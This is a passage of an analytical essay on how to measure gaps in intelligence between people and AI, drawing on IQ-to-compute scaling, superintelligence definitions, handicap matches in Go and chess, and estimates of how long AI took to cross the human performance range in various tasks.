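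Questions on IQ tests produce similar curves. Some tests use item response theory, which gives each question a curve showing how the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. Going from a 10% to a 90% chance typically takes about 50 IQ points. The author matches the two widths and concludes that 50 IQ points correspond to one tenfold increase in compute. Scores from item response theory also line up well with ordinary IQs between about 70 and 145, which the author takes as a sign that IQ is already close to a logarithmic scale.

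If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 50 IQ points, going from IQ 100 to IQ 1000 would take 18 such increases, and the author doubts that physical limits would allow so many. The estimate is very uncertain, and the author's range of 25 to 100 points per increase would mean 9 to 36 increases. On one set of IQ questions kept off the internet, AI scores rose by only 15 to 20 points a year while effective compute grew about tenfold a year. At that rate, reaching 1000 would take about 50 tenfold increases. The author thinks this rate is too low because AI models are much better at some kinds of question than others.

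A reader of the essay objected that these curves get their shape from how tests are designed. Nobody publishes a benchmark that models can already pass, and designers make each one hard enough that it won't become too easy too soon. Any fixed test also leaves less room for improvement as scores rise. The reader thought the curves would look much the same however fast AI was improving.

This is a strong objection to using the S-shape as evidence, because any score that can't go below 0% or above 100% has to flatten at both ends. It also reasonably explains the similar widths. If designers aim for a benchmark that will last about a year, and effective compute grows about tenfold a year, the average width will be about one tenfold increase in compute, whatever intelligence is like. The author replied that the logarithmic scale still gives the simplest description of the data. That is a good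 reason to plot benchmarks on it, but it doesn't show that the gaps on it are equal in any other respect.

A better test would use individual questions that nobody had chosen for how long they would last, and measure the width of each question's curve for both AI models and people. The essay's author suggests a version of this experiment with unpublished questions and says that nobody has done it properly. Even then, matching the widths would assume that a difference between two people is the same kind of difference as one between two training runs. The author concedes that a 50-point IQ gap is unlikely to mean that one person's brain does ten times as much computing as another's.

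Other measures of the same models give a different unit. When developers train a language model to predict text, its avoidable prediction error falls by a roughly constant percentage with each tenfold increase in compute. If every increase removed a tenth of the remaining error, an error of 100 would fall to 90, then 81, then 73. The drops of 10, 9 and 8 get smaller even though the steps in log compute are equal.

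Log compute is most useful for questions about cost. It can show that two improvements need the same number of tenfold increases in compute, but not that they give equal advantages.

### Superintelligence as a multiple of a human gap

Some forecasters use a gap between people as the unit for superintelligence instead of choosing a number. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the rapid AI progress scenario *AI 2027*, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that is "2x better at every cognitive task", where the unit is the best human professional's lead over the median professional.

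They define a superintelligent AI researcher similarly. They take the gap between the median and the best researcher at a leading AI company, and place the machine twice that gap above the best. For this milestone they explain that the multiple means the machine's lead over the best researcher must be "2 doublings more" than that researcher's own lead over the median, which they restate as a difference "2x greater in log space". They measure skill roughly by the value of a researcher's labour.

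Much depends on the wording. Suppose, for example, that an hour of the median researcher's work is worth 1 unit and an hour of the best researcher's is worth 8, which is three doublings more.

| Meaning of "twice the gap" | Value of an hour of the machine's work |
|---|---|
| Twice the difference in value | 22 |
| Twice the ratio | 128 |
| Two more doublings than the human gap | 256 |
| Twice as many doublings as the human gap | 512 |

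Kokotajlo and Lifland's explanation contains both of the last two meanings. These meanings are equivalent only if the best researcher is exactly two doublings above the median, or four times as good. The phrase about log space suggests that they intend the last one.

The later AI Futures Project definition puts the gap between a superintelligence and the best humans at "2x greater than the gap between the best humans and the median professional". It applies to "virtually all" cognitive tasks, whereas the original applied to every one. This change matters because there are some tasks at which no machine could outperform the best humans. Any careful adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine could meet the original definition if that game counted as a cognitive task.

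In chess, what such a definition requires depends on the unit. With the median player rated 1000 and the best human 3000, a machine twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median would need a rating of 7000. The strongest chess programs are rated roughly 3600, so they would fall far short, even though people practically never beat them. On the strength scale, the same definition requires a rating of only about 3190, which the programs easily exceed.

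In Go, even a perfect player could fail the test. An 8 kyu player is 13 stones below a 6 dan amateur, and professionals are stronger than that. So if 8 kyu is typical, a superintelligent player would have to be more than 26 stones above the best human. By the earlier estimate, a perfect player would be only three or four stones above a world champion, though the gap measured in odds of winning would be infinite.

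These definitions still have an advantage over Chalmers's, which uses the gap between a mouse and a person. Researchers can give the median and the best professional the same work and compare the results, which they can't do with a mouse and a person. The comparison also depends on who counts as a professional. Kokotajlo and Lifland use one company's researchers for their research milestone but a whole profession for general superintelligence. A leading company hires selectively, so its median researcher is probably closer to the best than the whole field's median is, which makes the gap used as the unit smaller.

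### An explosion on one measure

Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion also needs a unit of intelligence. He relies on a proportionality thesis to get from machines that design slightly better machines to superintelligence. Under this thesis, an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

He accepts that the thesis might fail because of diminishing returns. A 10% increase in one generation might lead to only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. If the increases kept halving, the total increase would never exceed about 21%.

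But a percentage increase in intelligence depends on the scale. The table shows two sets of labels for the same four machines. Each label *x* in the first set becomes 200 − 10,000/*x* in the second, which keeps the machines in the same order.

| Machine | First label | Increase | Second label | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | | 100 | |
| B | 110 | 10% | 109.1 | 9.1% |
| C | 121 | 10% | 117.4 | 7.6% |
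| D | 133.1 | 10% | 124.9 | 6.4% |

If the series continues, the first set of labels grows without limit, while the second approaches 200 and never reaches it. Both sets describe the same machines with the same abilities, but someone who saw only the first would call the growth an explosion, and someone who saw only the second would think that progress was running out.

Chalmers anticipates this kind of rescaling and asks only for a measure that fits people's intuitive sense of intelligence. This might be enough for the first few machines. It helps less later in the series, because nobody has intuitions about how machine 40 compares with machine 41 when both are far beyond any mind people have met.

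He also offers a version of the argument that doesn't use the word "intelligence". It needs only a capacity that is linked to other abilities people care about, and whose growth brings proportionate growth in the ability to create systems with more of that capacity. Judging whether growth is proportionate still requires a unit, but a unit is easier to find for a narrow capacity. If the capacity is making AI training cheaper, for example, researchers can measure the cost of training a model to a fixed standard and see whether each generation of machines cuts it by the same percentage.

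## How much advantage a gap gives

We can measure how much advantage a gap gives by finding the handicap that makes the contest fair. If a chess master starts without a queen and still wins half the games against a beginner, the master's extra skill is worth a queen against that beginner. This method doesn't need a unit of intelligence, because the handicap is counted in familiar units such as Go stones, chess pieces or minutes on the clock.

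A handicap also shows whether a head start can make up for a lack of skill. This matters to someone worried about losing to a more capable opponent, because real opponents rarely start from equal positions.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap. The Korea Times reported that the match marked ten years since Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo on even terms.

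Shin had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't calculate while Shin was thinking.

Many experts thought that even one win would be a success for Shin, and some analysts suggested that he might need six stones. But in Kyunghyang Shinmun's *알파고 이후 10년…‘인류 최강’ 신진서, AI와 ‘반상의 대결’*, he said that in practice games before he was offered the match, he had never lost with three stones and never won with two. He began to win some two-stone games once he prepared for it.

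The two stones gave Shin a lead of about 18.5 points. The last column of the table shows how far below that lead he finished.

| Game | Result | Moves | Points KataGo gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Shin resigned, about 28.8 points behind | 245 | 47 |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 | 14 |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 | 7 |

In the first game, KataGo approached one of Shin's corner stones from an unusual distance. Son reported that Shin thought the move might have lost KataGo about a point, but that Shin said it made a month of preparation useless. Shin later lost a fight on the lower side of the board, where KataGo captured five of his stones.

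Shin began the second game with a long opening sequence he knew by heart. He played more than 50 moves of it without a mistake, and by then a quarter of the board was settled, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily. This left KataGo less room to catch up. Shin had promised to avoid fighting, but in the middle of the game he cut a large group of KataGo's stones in two and was still ahead after the fight that followed.

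The third game was quieter. Nate Morse, the Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed, thinks Shin deliberately gave up small amounts of territory to keep the position simple.

Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones, and three games are too few to tell whether he could. If his chance of winning each game were 30%, he would win at least two out of three 22% of the time. If it were 80%, he would do so 90% of the time. According to Morse, professionals win about 10% of casual games in which another program, FineArt, gives them two stones. A chance that low is harder to believe for Shin, since he would then win two or more games only 3% of the time.

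The commentator Park Jung-sang, a professional player, credited the result to what humans had learned from AI. He said that even three stones would have been difficult without the past ten years of training with it. That is plausible, since professionals now study with programs like KataGo every day. But Shin went from winning no two-stone games in practice to winning some after a short period of special preparation, so part of his success probably came from learning to protect a lead against this kind of opponent, which is different from closing the gap in an even game.

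### Two stones and near-certain defeat

Before the match, Shin said that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", but that three stones would give him the advantage. Both statements can be true of the same two players, even though two stones is a small handicap in Go and being unable to win an even game may suggest a much larger gap.

In the third game, KataGo gained 7 points over Shin's 110 or so moves, or about 0.06 points per move. Morse says that KataGo mostly beats people because they slowly accumulate losses too small for anyone to call mistakes. Losing 7 points didn't matter when Shin had a head start of 18.5, but in an even game he would have lost. If he had lost 14 points, as he did in the second game, he would have lost an even game by a clear margin.

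Shin would presumably have played an even game differently, since he would have had no lead to protect. In Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다*, he said that defence would be unlikely to win an even game, so he would have to return to his usual fighting style. But he had put his chances at below 10% if a game turned into a fight, even with two extra stones, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo*.

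The European Go Federation's rating formula can give a rough idea of what this gap means in a game without a handicap. Under the federation's rules, a two-stone handicap makes up for 150 rating points. Suppose that this handicap would give Shin and KataGo equal chances of winning, and that Shin's rating is 3000, a little above the federation's figure for an ordinary top-ranked professional. Without the handicap, the odds would then be 128 to 1 in KataGo's favor.

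The federation fitted its formula to games between people, so 128 to 1 is only an illustration. Wang and colleagues had earlier estimated that KataGo was more than 600 Elo points above the best human, which would mean odds of at least 32 to 1. On either figure, Shin would lose nearly every even game, but a two-stone head start might make the contest fair.

### Chess without a knight, a rook or a queen

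Chess players give handicaps, called odds, by removing some of their own pieces before the game. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, have set up versions of it to play this way. In the table, 3+2 means each player has three minutes for the game plus two seconds per move. Games of this length are called blitz, games of about a minute are bullet, and games of an hour or more are classical.

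| Date | Opponent | Leela starts without | Time | Score, opponent first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | 5+3, later shorter | 7–3 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | 10+5, later 3+2 | 4.5–9.5 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60+30 | 4.5–3.5 |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3+2 | 0.5–8.5 |
| By mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Queen | Bullet | Drawn match |
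| By mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | 2–14 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | 4.5–9.5 |
| November 2025 | 17 club players and masters | Rook | 90+30 | 9–22 |
| Early 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen, in return for Xiong's knight | 3+1 | 20–14 |

All the named opponents are grandmasters, and Caruana was ranked second in the world when he played. Between strong players, an extra knight normally decides the game. *Leela vs GM David Navara* (Naphthalin, 2024) records that as recently as 2020 to 2022, four grandmasters won all their matches against the program Komodo at knight odds. Those games were slower, at 15+10.

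Thinking time makes a very large difference. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives Liang's results overall and at 3+2. He lost the ten games at 3+2 by 2 to 8, but won the four slower ones by 2.5 to 1.5. Benjamin was rated far below Caruana, yet he won a classical match at the same odds at which Caruana lost heavily in blitz. According to the discussion quoted by Blass (2025) in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, Benjamin won his first two games, and Leela scored 3 to 2 in the last five after its operators let it search for longer.

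Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* makes a similar comparison at rook odds. In blitz against some of the world's top 50 blitz players, Leela scored as well as a 2909-rated player would without a handicap. In the classical games of November 2025, it scored only as well as a 2321-rated player would. Leela moved at blitz speed in both, so most of the roughly 600-point difference probably came from its opponents having more time to think.

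On this evidence, the Leela team estimates that a classical game at rook odds would be fair for a player rated about 2400, and one at knight odds for a player rated about 2600. Few people reach either level, so most chess players would lose to Leela even at classical speed and with an extra rook. In Jerusalem, every player who beat Leela at rook odds scored at least 97% for accuracy, which the website Lichess calculates by checking each move with a chess program.

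Nakamura's three matches show how hard it is to guess what a handicap is worth. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Nakamura expected to do much better with an extra rook than with an extra knight, and was surprised to lose. He scored 32% with the rook and 12.5% with the knight, though Leela ran on faster hardware in the rook match. Chess books usually value a knight at three pawns and a rook at five. The Leela team now values the knight handicap at about three pawns and the rook handicap at about four, because the textbook values describe the end of a game better than the start.

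Kaufman also tried to estimate how much time would have made Nakamura's knight match even. In Kaufman, in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, he suggests 10+5. Another participant objected that Nakamura would then have to be 338 Elo points stronger at 10+5 than at 3+2, which seemed far too much. (A score of 2 to 14 corresponds to a deficit of 338 points.)

At queen odds, people do badly when they have almost no time. By late January 2025, Leela had won 338 games, drawn 50 and lost 58 in one-minute games against players with bullet ratings above 3000 on Lichess, where ratings run well above FIDE's. Adding even one second a move can change the result. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a prize for the first titled player to beat Leela over a series of blitz games in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent without a knight. Beating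 Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so an extra second a move gave players over a minute more, on top of their original three minutes. Xiong was still the only player to win the prize.

### Exploiting errors and playing perfectly

A chess program usually chooses moves by assuming that its opponent will reply as well as possible. This works well in an even game, but it can be a poor way to recover from a large disadvantage. When the program is a knight down, every move may lose against perfect replies, and the move that loses most slowly against them may be the easiest one for a human to answer.

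Suppose Leela can choose between two moves. The first leaves it the equivalent of three pawns behind, and its opponent will find a good reply 99% of the time. The second leaves it four pawns behind, but a good reply is hard to see and the opponent will find one only 70% of the time. If the opponent wins with a good reply and loses without one, Leela wins 1% of games with the first move and 30% with the second. A program that assumes perfect replies would choose the first.

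Leela's developers first dealt with this through a setting called contempt, which makes the program play as though its opponent were weaker. Sadler (2024) explains in *GM David Navara* that in odds games, keeping the position tense matters much more than playing the best moves, and that Leela often has to sacrifice even more pawns to do so. Leela already had the contempt setting when it lost to Navara. By the match with Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, the developers had also trained a network specifically for odds games, and they credit it with most of the improvement.

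Navara had prepared by playing through more than 250 of Leela's games. He then followed five rules, including exchanging queens when possible, keeping positions quiet and watching the clock. His approach was much like Shin's in Go, where the player with the head start tries to simplify the game while the stronger player tries to keep it complicated.

One forum member thought that Leela's tricky style would probably work less well against other chess programs than against people. Kaufman disagreed, arguing that a player who is behind should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, because being down 9 to 8 is better than being down 5 to 4. Some of what looks like a trick against human weakness is therefore good play from a bad position.

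KataGo has a handicap mode based on the same idea. Morse explains that its developers trained a copy that looks at many continuations against a copy that looks at fewer. The first copy learned aggressive moves that an opponent who sees less will struggle to answer. He believes this mode was off during the match with Shin, and that KataGo might have won the second game with it on. If so, KataGo could have given a handicap of more than two stones.

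Exploiting an opponent's errors depends on predicting them correctly. Morse says KataGo treated the long opening sequence in the second game as very difficult for its opponent because its input doesn't show that it is playing a person who has memorised the moves. But the sequence was one of the safest parts of the game for Shin.

A perfect player therefore isn't necessarily the one who could give the largest handicap. Lantz compares this to poker, where a perfect strategy can't be exploited but wins less money from a drunk tourist than a strategy designed to take advantage of his mistakes. Similarly, a Go program with a model of its opponent's habits might overcome a larger handicap than a player who knew only which moves were theoretically correct.

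### Performance ceilings

Noughts and crosses has a very low performance ceiling, meaning that the best possible result is easy to reach. A careful adult can draw every game, so even the most intelligent opponent imaginable will never beat one. The same opponent could still beat a child, because its advantage depends on how many mistakes the other player makes.

Go has a ceiling too, but nobody knows exactly where it is. Morse believes that KataGo is within one stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play, and perhaps within 7 or 8 points. He thinks this because the best programs beat each other by very small margins, and most of the mistakes he sees lose a fraction of a point.

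Together with Shin's result, this gives a rough estimate of how far the best human is from perfect play. A two-stone handicap is worth about one and a half full stones, because Black would have moved first anyway. If that is the gap between Shin and KataGo, and KataGo is at most another stone from perfect play, then Shin is at most about two and a half stones from it. A perfect player could then give him a handicap of about three stones, which is at the lower end of gennan's earlier estimate of three or four for a world champion.

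The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first gap comes from three games and the second from one teacher's impression of games between programs. Programs trained in similar ways may also share blind spots. Neither would then exploit the other's mistakes, and the game would look more accurate than it was. KataGo and other programs shared one such blind spot, involving rings of stones.

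Researchers can directly measure how far a Go program is from perfect play only in positions that an exact solver, a program that works out the correct result with certainty, can handle. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) matched KataGo against such a solver, and KataGo succeeded in 90.8% of the matches. A program far stronger than any human can therefore still fail in positions where the right answer is known. Solvers can't handle a full-sized board from the first move, so this result doesn't show how many points KataGo loses in a normal game.

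Even if perfect play is only three stones above Shin, a player slightly closer to perfect than Shin could still win nearly every even game between them, because the margin of a win doesn't count in Go. Whether a small remaining gap in skill matters depends on what the contest rewards.

### From games to long projects

Something similar to KataGo's slow gains can happen in work with many steps. Suppose a project has 100 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. A person who gets each step right 98% of the time will complete the project only 13% of the time. A machine that gets each step right 99.5% of the time will complete it 61% of the time. The machine's lead on a single step is 1.5 percentage points, which a short test would probably miss, but it completes the project more than four times as often.

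Most real projects can tolerate more mistakes than this, because people check their work. If reviewers fix nine mistakes out of ten, the person completes 82% of projects correctly and the machine 95%. The machine's lead is now fairly modest, even though its skill at each step hasn't changed.

In other projects, most of the time goes on steps that thinking can't speed up. Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and eight years to test in patients. A machine that did the design work a thousand times as fast as people would cut the total from ten years to just over eight. The tests would still take eight years, however intelligent the machine was.

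Greater intelligence could still help by choosing better drugs to test. If one tested drug in ten succeeds, and a machine chooses candidates well enough that one in five does, the same number of trials could produce twice as many useful drugs, even though the eight-year limit still applies to each trial.

Missing information can be a harder limit. If two illnesses have identical symptoms and one accounts for 70% of cases, a doctor with no test to tell them apart can be right 70% of the time by always naming the more common one. Nobody with the same information can do better. A more intelligent doctor might invent a test, but until then their diagnoses would be no more accurate.

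Kaj Sotala examines these limits in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017). He draws on research on human experts to identify two main parts of their skill, pattern recognition and mental simulation. Pattern recognition lets a chess master or a firefighter quickly see what kind of situation they are in, and simulation lets them work out what would happen if they acted in a certain way. Sotala considers how AI might improve on people at both, and concludes that there are real limits to prediction but that AI could probably still be substantially more capable than humans.

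Prediction is most limited where small errors grow quickly. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measuring today's weather ten times as accurately would extend useful forecasts by less than a week, and measuring it a thousand times as accurately would extend them by about 20 days. Each tenfold gain in accuracy adds the same number of days, so a forecaster with vastly better instruments and understanding would still know little about the weather a year from now.

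However, people often succeed without predicting far ahead. A sailor can cross a bay by noticing changes in the wind and responding in time, without knowing next month's weather. Someone who predicts slightly better over short periods and adjusts the plan at every step can build up a large lead over a long journey, even if nobody could have planned it in detail at the start.

### How much room there is above people

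Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that few real-world tasks leave as much room to outperform people as chess does. In many tasks, they think, people are already close to the best possible performance, and most of the remaining error comes from chance. For example, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, especially if those people work in teams with simple software. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

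Forecasting shows how an AI can have little room to outperform a good human, and also why that limit may matter less than it seems. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and a good human forecaster puts it at 70%. A common scoring method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The human will average 0.17 and a perfect forecaster 0.16. Nearly all of the human's error is therefore due to chance, and on this measure an AI could improve on the human by at most 0.01.

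Now suppose the two can bet on 100 separate events of this kind, at odds that would be fair if the human's 70% were right. The perfect forecaster stakes a third of her money each time. A win increases her money by about 14%, and a loss reduces it by a third. If she wins 80 bets and loses 20, as she should expect to, she ends with about 13 times what she started with. Her advantage hardly shows in the forecasting score, but it earns her a lot of money because her gains compound.

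This example assumes that someone keeps accepting her bets and never learns from losing, which is unrealistic. It also assumes that she knows the true probabilities. But it shows that even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people forecast almost as well as possible, a better forecaster could still have a large advantage wherever small gains compound.

Their second example, persuasion, differs from forecasting because its ceiling depends on the person being persuaded, whereas chance limits all forecasters equally. Persuasion is more like playing chess at odds, where Leela wins by finding positions in which a particular kind of opponent tends to go wrong. Even if the best human persuaders make few mistakes, that doesn't show how many exploitable weaknesses their listeners have.

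A machine could also have an advantage without being better than the best people at any single task. If a program matched the best human forecaster, its owner could run thousands of copies at once and get forecasts for every election, shipping route and harvest in the world, while the human would have time for only a few. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about the quality of each answer, so it doesn't rule this out. The advantage would depend on the cost of running the copies and on whether many good forecasts are worth much more than a few.

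People also find it hard to judge how much better than them it is possible to be. According to the Leela team, it seemed obvious for decades that a master with an extra rook would beat any program in a classical game, but this turned out to be wrong. Go analysts, by contrast, overestimated the gap when they suggested that Shin might need six stones. Both groups knew their games very well, and it took matches to correct them. Nobody has run a comparable test for most real tasks, so claims that people are close to the best possible performance, or far below it, are much less certain.

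## How wide the human range is

How long AI takes to go from matching a weak human performer to matching the best depends on how far apart those two people are. In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that they are very close. He writes that people deal socially only with other people, so the range of intelligence seems to them to run from the "village idiot" to Einstein. He draws a longer line that continues far to the right, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near its left end and the last two side by side.

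His reason is that the village idiot's brain is so similar to Einstein's. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between the two men may be minor "engine tweaks". He thinks the village idiot's brain is far more like Einstein's than like a chimpanzee's. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

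Scott Alexander adds dates to the essay's argument in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. Suppose AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030. If the steps between these levels are equal, it matches an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. If Yudkowsky is right, it might match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. Nick Bostrom took up the comparison in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), mainly to suggest how far above Einstein a machine might be.

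### What the line measures

Yudkowsky specifies that his distances are in "the space of brain designs". Other versions of the argument use other quantities. Alexander's earlier FAQ used evolutionary time, and the online essay *plenty of room above us* uses "efficient cross-domain optimization", roughly the ability to achieve goals efficiently in many areas.

Even brain design doesn't clearly support his diagram. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, a blog that carried the 2008 essay, pointed out that a mouse also has a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. If having these parts determined a creature's place on the scale, a mouse would also be right next to Einstein.

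Brain size gives different results again. Alexander cites the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size. It is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The gap between mice and chimpanzees is larger as a ratio (fivefold against threefold), but the gap between chimpanzees and humans is larger as a difference (5 against 2).

He also compares brain volumes. In a sample of 46 men, they ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzees' range from 275 to 500. The men's range of 450 cubic centimetres is nearly as wide as the gap of 550 between the smallest of their brains and a large chimpanzee's. But volume is a poor guide to ability, especially between species. A critic of Bostrom, quoted in the online reading guide *Superintelligence 8*, asks whether a supercomputer might be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse.

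In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Anna Salamon distinguished how much design effort a mind requires from what it can accomplish, which the diagram combines into one scale. She thought people were obviously close together in design effort, but less obviously so in accomplishment. Yudkowsky called this a "fair point", though he doubted that the two diagrams would differ as much as his commenters believed. He warned that anyone could put Einstein as far to the right as they liked by counting how often each mind had invented general relativity.

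| Quantity | Gap from village idiot to Einstein |
|---|---|
| Brain design | Tiny beside the gap from chimpanzee to village idiot |
| Evolutionary time | Close to zero |
| Brain volume | Possibly almost as large as the gap from a chimpanzee to a small human brain |
| Ability in theoretical physics | Enormous, since the chimpanzee and the village idiot both have almost none |
| Engineering effort needed to cross it with AI | Not known from any of the other rows |

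A forecast of AI progress depends on the amount of engineering required (the last row), but Yudkowsky's evidence is about differences in brain design (the first row). The argument is therefore incomplete without a reason to think that a small difference in brain design means a small amount of engineering.

### The broken rocket car

In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that the similarity of human brains is no reason to think the range of human intelligence is narrow. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look almost the same, though some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. An afternoon's work will fix a slow car with a broken fuel tank, because it already contains almost all the design work that a fast car requires. An inventor whose own car can't yet do two miles an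 hour still has that design work to do, and might need two centuries to catch up.

Similarly, two people may have the same brain design but differ in how many faults their brains have. An AI that performs like the less able person doesn't have that design, so its developers can't reach the other person's level by fixing a few faults. Grace's most extreme example is a corpse, whose brain may look much like a living one. AI passed the level of a dead person years ago, but that didn't mean it was about to match a living one.

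She also explains that faults would persist because each generation brings new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually. Suppose every child has one new harmful mutation on average, and selection removes 1% of the existing ones per generation. The number per person then settles at about 100, where selection removes as many as arise. If the mutations are scattered at random, most people will carry between 80 and 120. If each one lowers a person's score on some test by half a point, that alone creates a spread of 20 points.

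The spread in this example depends on the mutation rate, the strength of selection and the harm each mutation does, not on how hard it would be to design a better brain. People would therefore differ noticeably in ability whether improving on the human design was easy or nearly impossible. Grace allows an exception if the harm from a typical mutation is closely related to the difficulty of designing an equally large improvement.

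If she is right, the similarity of human brains is no evidence for either a fast or a slow crossing of the human range. To find evidence for a slow crossing, we have to look at what has happened when AI reached human level at particular tasks.

### How much people differ at tasks

AI Impacts collected measurements of how much people's performance varies. Shockley found in 1957 that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile, even though runners' bodies have nearly the same design.

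Most of these people were skilled enough to enter their field, which suggests they were better at it than average, so the whole population probably varies more. But the figures reflect more than differences in intelligence. One researcher may publish ten times as much as another because of better training or more helpful colleagues, and AI Impacts acknowledges that learning and non-cognitive skills could account for much of the variation. The size of the gap also depends on the unit and the test. With easier questions, few of the Putnam entrants would have scored zero, and the weakest and strongest would have looked closer together.

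Yudkowsky made a related objection in 2008. Two Einsteins with identical brains would achieve very different things if one spent his life in an asylum and the other was free to do physics. Yudkowsky wanted his line to represent whatever in the brain produces achievements, which task performance measures only indirectly.

### How long AI took

AI Impacts also looked at how long programs took to get from a low human level to a high one.

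| Task | Starting level | Final level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human, 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Close to the world champion, 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Better than beginners, by 1987 | Best human, 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 20 |
| Diagnosing eye disease | Just below specialists, 1996 | Specialists, 2016 | 20 |
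| Labelling photographs | Untrained people, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

The chess figure comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The count starts with a 1957 program whose rating one author estimated at about 800, and ends when the program Rybka reached 2902, above Garry Kasparov's 2851. Rybka's and Kasparov's ratings come from different lists, so the end date is approximate. Ending the count at Deep Blue's 1997 match win against Kasparov would give 40 years, but one match doesn't prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. The 1957 program seems to have been the first that could play a complete game. If so, chess programs were in the human range almost from the start and stayed there for about half a century.

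AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* estimates that the crossing took at least 33 years and probably about 38. In 1994, the program Chinook drew six games against the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) establishes only that Go programs had passed beginner level by 1987, so AI may have taken much longer than 30 years to cross the human range in Go.

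The StarCraft dates are less reliable. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) bases the starting date on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The two dates also come from different games, the original StarCraft and StarCraft II. The final level is that of a professional apparently ranked 13th that year, so the program may not have passed the best human.

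Diabetic retinopathy is an eye disease in which high blood sugar damages the back of the eye. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, estimates that AI took about ten years to cross the human range, but her starting and finishing dates are 20 years apart. The 1996 program detected 88% of cases, while specialists detected 82% on average, but it correctly cleared only 84% of healthy eyes, while specialists cleared 95%. How it compares overall therefore depends on how a patient weighs a missed case against a false alarm. Even if the dates are right, they cover only the top of the human range, because the program started so close to the specialists.

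Programs crossed the human range quickly in photograph labelling. In the ImageNet test, a person or program gets five guesses at what a picture contains. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five untrained people got between 74% and 89% of the pictures right, with a median of 81%. A program reached 84.7% in 2012, and another reached 95.5% in 2015, just above the 94.9% scored by the better of two trained people. But few people have practised this task seriously. If thousands had spent years on it, as chess players do, the best might well have beaten the 2015 program, and the crossing would have taken longer.

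### Whether games are typical

Most of the slow crossings are in games, and researchers can measure a crossing only where they have tested programs against people of different skill levels. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an attempt to collect more cases, found that for some tasks researchers had tested programs only against experts, so nobody can tell when AI passed beginners at those tasks.

Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, notes that AI took about two decades to cross the human range in backgammon, and that translation and driving also seemed to improve gradually. She found fewer clear cases where the crossing took years instead of decades, and they mostly involved easy or narrow tasks such as arithmetic. She thinks an AI made up of many slowly improving skills would probably improve slowly overall, because the skills would pass through the human range at different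 times.

One of Grace's readers objected that good chess players have usually had years of training as well as natural ability. The 49 years might therefore mostly measure the difference that training makes. The reader suggested that to measure the range of general ability, we would have to compare people with the same amount of practice, perhaps none. This is a serious problem for anyone using chess as evidence against Yudkowsky, whose argument is about brains. It matters less for predicting when AI will be able to do a job, because an employer would compare the AI with trained people.

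Grace herself gives a reason why general AI might improve faster than chess programs did. A chess program gains about 30 to 60 Elo points when its hardware speed doubles, but she roughly estimates that doubling the size of a human brain would add 300.

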